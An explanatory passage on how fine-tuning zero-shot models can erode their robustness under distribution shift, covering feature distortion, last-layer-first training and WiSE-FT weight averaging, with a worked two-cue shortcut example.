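Zero-shot models that do badly on a specialised task can be fine-tuned on labelled examples, which usually raises accuracy but can remove some of the robustness gained in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained models lie above the line early in fine-tuning and move towards it as training continues, so their effective robustness shrinks as they become more accurate on the new task.

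In the two-cue example, fine-tuning on the original training data can turn a pretrained model's score of $1.73 \times \text{core}$ into the ERM score of $1.73 \times \text{core} + 2.94 \times \text{shortcut}$. In-distribution accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, but the model's prediction then matches the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree.

Fine-tuning can also damage features that the model already has. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only a new last layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate in distribution but 7 points less accurate out of distribution. They attributed the lower out-of-distribution accuracy to starting with a random last layer. While that layer is still poor, its errors change the features for the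 training images, and the features for other kinds of image no longer fit the new layer. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network largely avoided this drop in accuracy.

Another remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. If $\theta_0$ are the zero-shot model's weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

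$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. SWAD and DiWA, by contrast, average only weights from during or after fine-tuning.

In the two-cue example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged score is $1.73 \times \text{core} + 1.47 \times \text{shortcut}$. The prediction follows the core cue whenever the cues disagree, so accuracy returns to 85% in every domain, and the model loses the 10 points of in-distribution accuracy that fine-tuning had added. If $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.59, the prediction follows the shortcut again when the cues disagree.

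Real networks can do better than this example suggests, because they learn useful features as well as shortcuts during fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues report that WiSE-FT improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier work, and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The method depends on the zero-shot model already being robust on the task, so averaging can restore little robustness if that model is close to guessing on tissue slides.
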